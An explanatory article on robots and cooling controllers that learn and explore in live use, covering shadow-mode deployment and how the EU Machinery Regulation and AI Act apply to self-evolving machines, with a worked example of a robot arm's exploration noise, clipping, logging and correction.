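Some factories already use robots that their own workers train. According to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’*, which draws on a company release, workers show the robot a task, watch it try and correct it on the spot. At a plastics business, the robots tend 3D printers overnight, removing the print beds, working the latches and pressing the controls. Another customer uses a cell of three robots to take apart old hard drives. Evertiq does not report whether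 the robots add random variation to their movements, which matters overnight because the workers who correct them by day may have gone home. It also gives no figures for incidents or corrections.

Learning can also stop before production starts. The robots in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) picked up, inserted and soldered parts on a live electric-motor line at the Neuromeka factory in Pohang, South Korea. They worked without a fence on a floor shared with people. Their controllers had learned each task from less than 20 minutes of real data and appear not to have kept learning during production. The production figures include pauses for safety and material handling, so they reflect time lost to sharing a floor with people, but they don't measure the effects of exploring there.

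### Cooling plants and supercomputers

A building's cooling system reacts slowly, which gives software and staff more time to catch a bad command than they have with a robot arm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two live experiments that Luo and colleagues published in 2022, carried out in commercial buildings with the equipment company Trane. The learner acted as a supervisor, which normally means that it chose targets for the plant's own controllers to follow. It selected each command in three steps:

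1. It ruled out commands that broke a fixed limit on the command itself.
2. It ruled out commands that it predicted would push a future sensor reading, such as a temperature, past a limit.
3. From the rest it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally explored, guided by how uncertain its predictions were.

The design guarantees the limits in the first step, but those in the second depend on the accuracy of the prediction. The exploration differs from epsilon-greedy choice because the learner chooses only from commands that have passed both checks. The survey treats the work as two field experiments, not as evidence of lasting, widespread use. It does not count Google's data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning unless a public first-hand source confirms it.

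A controller can avoid live exploration by learning from a plant's past records. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a report that this kind of offline learning produced energy savings of 14–21% in a working data centre. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated test bed for liquid-cooled supercomputers, describes an even more cautious approach. Engineers train the controller in simulation, test it with real control hardware, and then connect it to a live data centre in "shadow mode". In this mode, the controller receives real sensor readings and calculates commands, but the software only logs the commands without carrying them out. If the logs look good, the engineers put the controller into service in phases.

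Shadow mode carries no physical risk, but it provides no evidence about the results of the new commands, because the plant still follows the old controller. Suppose the learner would have slowed a pump that the old controller kept at full speed. The log records the disagreement but not the temperature that the slower pump would have produced. The learner has to try the command before anyone can know, so the first phase of real use is still an experiment.

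### What the Machinery Regulation requires

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces a 2006 directive on the safety of machinery. The regulation covers factory arms and warehouse carts. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Road vehicles are excluded because they have their own rules, but machinery mounted on them is covered. The regulation also excludes machines specially built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, probably including robots like the Open Ant.

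Several of the regulation's requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some degree of autonomy. The regulation doesn't define the phrase, and Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, warns that it may cover much more than many technologists assume. A robot arm that keeps updating its policy while it works surely qualifies. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a machine whose policy was learned beforehand and no longer changes.

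For these machines, the main requirements are:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise later, as far as they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale and result from the way it is meant to evolve.
- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
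- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

Another rule, which applies to all machinery, prohibits the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules where the change could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase".

A component that uses machine learning, evolves by itself and performs a safety function also needs a special conformity assessment, because it is on a short list of high-risk products. The learned filter in *FAITH* could fall into this group if it kept learning after sale. A randomly exploring policy does not fall into it if a fence, a fixed speed limit and an ordinary emergency stop provide the protection. The law is therefore stricter about a learned filter than about the random policy whose commands it checks. That makes sense, because if the filter fails, nothing else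 may stop a bad command from harming someone. The stricter rule also gives manufacturers a reason to choose simple safeguards that do not learn.

### How the AI Act now applies to machines

If a high-risk AI system keeps learning after sale, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires its developers to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. Every exploring robot's outputs influence its later inputs, since its actions determine which data it collects next.

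Article 15 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products governed by their own sector's law. The European Commission now has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start on the same day for AI in other regulated products, and on 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. Eurogip, a French occupational safety body, explains that a manufacturer should not need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. But for up to a year and a half from January 2027, a new factory arm may have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's current, much more general requirements.

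It is also unclear which learned policies the new requirements will cover. One way a policy can be classed as high-risk is as a "safety component". Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the introduction to the 2026 regulation, systems meant only for automation or better performance do not perform a safety function. A policy that explores to speed up assembly therefore does not meet the first criterion, but it could meet the second, because a bad command from it could injure someone.

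ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the general international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, distinguishes between using AI to perform a safety function and using ordinary safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment. A robot arm that explores under a fixed force limit is an example of the second. Until the European Union recognises AI standards for machinery, manufacturers may rely on those it recognises under the AI Act.

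### A factory arm that goes on exploring after delivery

Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot arm that fits metal parts into housings and continues to train with SAC in the customer's factory. The arm receives 30 target positions a second, each of which is the policy's output plus Gaussian noise. The manufacturer has defined the arm's movement space as a box around the workbench.

If the policy's target is 3 cm inside the edge of the box and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the noisy target lands outside the box about once every 25 seconds. The software therefore has to clip the target after adding the noise, and leave enough room for the arm to stop inside the box.

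The rules for control systems also call for particular attention to parts that a machine might drop. Suppose the arm also has ten tool commands, one of which opens the gripper, and picks among them at random on 5% of steps. It would send the command to open the gripper about every seven seconds, so the designer has to exclude that command from the random choice while the arm is holding something.

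SAC adjusts the size of its noise as it learns, so the arm is changing one of its own settings. If larger noise could create a hazard, the rule on changes during the learning phase seems to require an upper limit that the learning algorithm cannot change. The same reasoning applies to a worker who teaches the arm a new movement. Neither the algorithm nor the people who train it must be able to change anything that safety depends on.

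The regulation sets no limit on the noise inside those boundaries. An arm may vary its position by 1 mm or by 3 cm within the same box. The regulation also doesn't distinguish white noise from red, although white noise can wear parts even within the force limits, as it did on David, and red noise can carry the arm much further. The European Union does require parts that can withstand the stresses of use, with allowance for fatigue, and instructions on how often to inspect them. A careful manufacturer would have an exploring arm inspected more often, but would find little published evidence on how much more often.

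The safety software's decisions must be kept on record for one year, and its versions for five. The rules do not require records of the random draws or the successive versions of the learned policy. After an accident, investigators might therefore find that the filter approved a command, but not whether the command came from the policy or from the noise. Storing the noise would take about 26 gigabytes for a year of non-stop work, at seven four-byte values per step.

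The public could not learn from these records how often such arms fail, either. The manufacturer has to hand them over only when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and only to show that the machine complies. EU countries also send the Commission accident data sorted by category of machine, but no category separates machines that explore from machines that don't.

A self-evolving machine must also, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. This is harder to reconcile with random commands, because if an arm draws fresh noise at every step, its exact next movement is set only a thirtieth of a second ahead. The arm could instead draw the noise for the next few seconds in advance and show the planned path on a screen or with a projector. This would be even easier with noise that lasts for a whole episode.

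An emergency stop ends the arm's current movement but doesn't correct the policy, which the arm will follow again when it restarts. The manufacturer should therefore also provide a way to restore an earlier version. The regulation gives no time limit for a correction. If a worker needs half a second to react, the arm will carry out another 15 random commands in that time.

The regulation is least specific about change over time. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that adds enough risk to require new guards or other protective measures. If the customer finds a hidden setting and raises the noise tenfold, that could qualify. The arm's own learning normally would not, because the manufacturer planned for it, so the original risk assessment has to cover policies the arm has not yet learned. The regulation does not specify how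 many updates the arm may make between tests, or what probability of failure the manufacturer may accept in the meantime.
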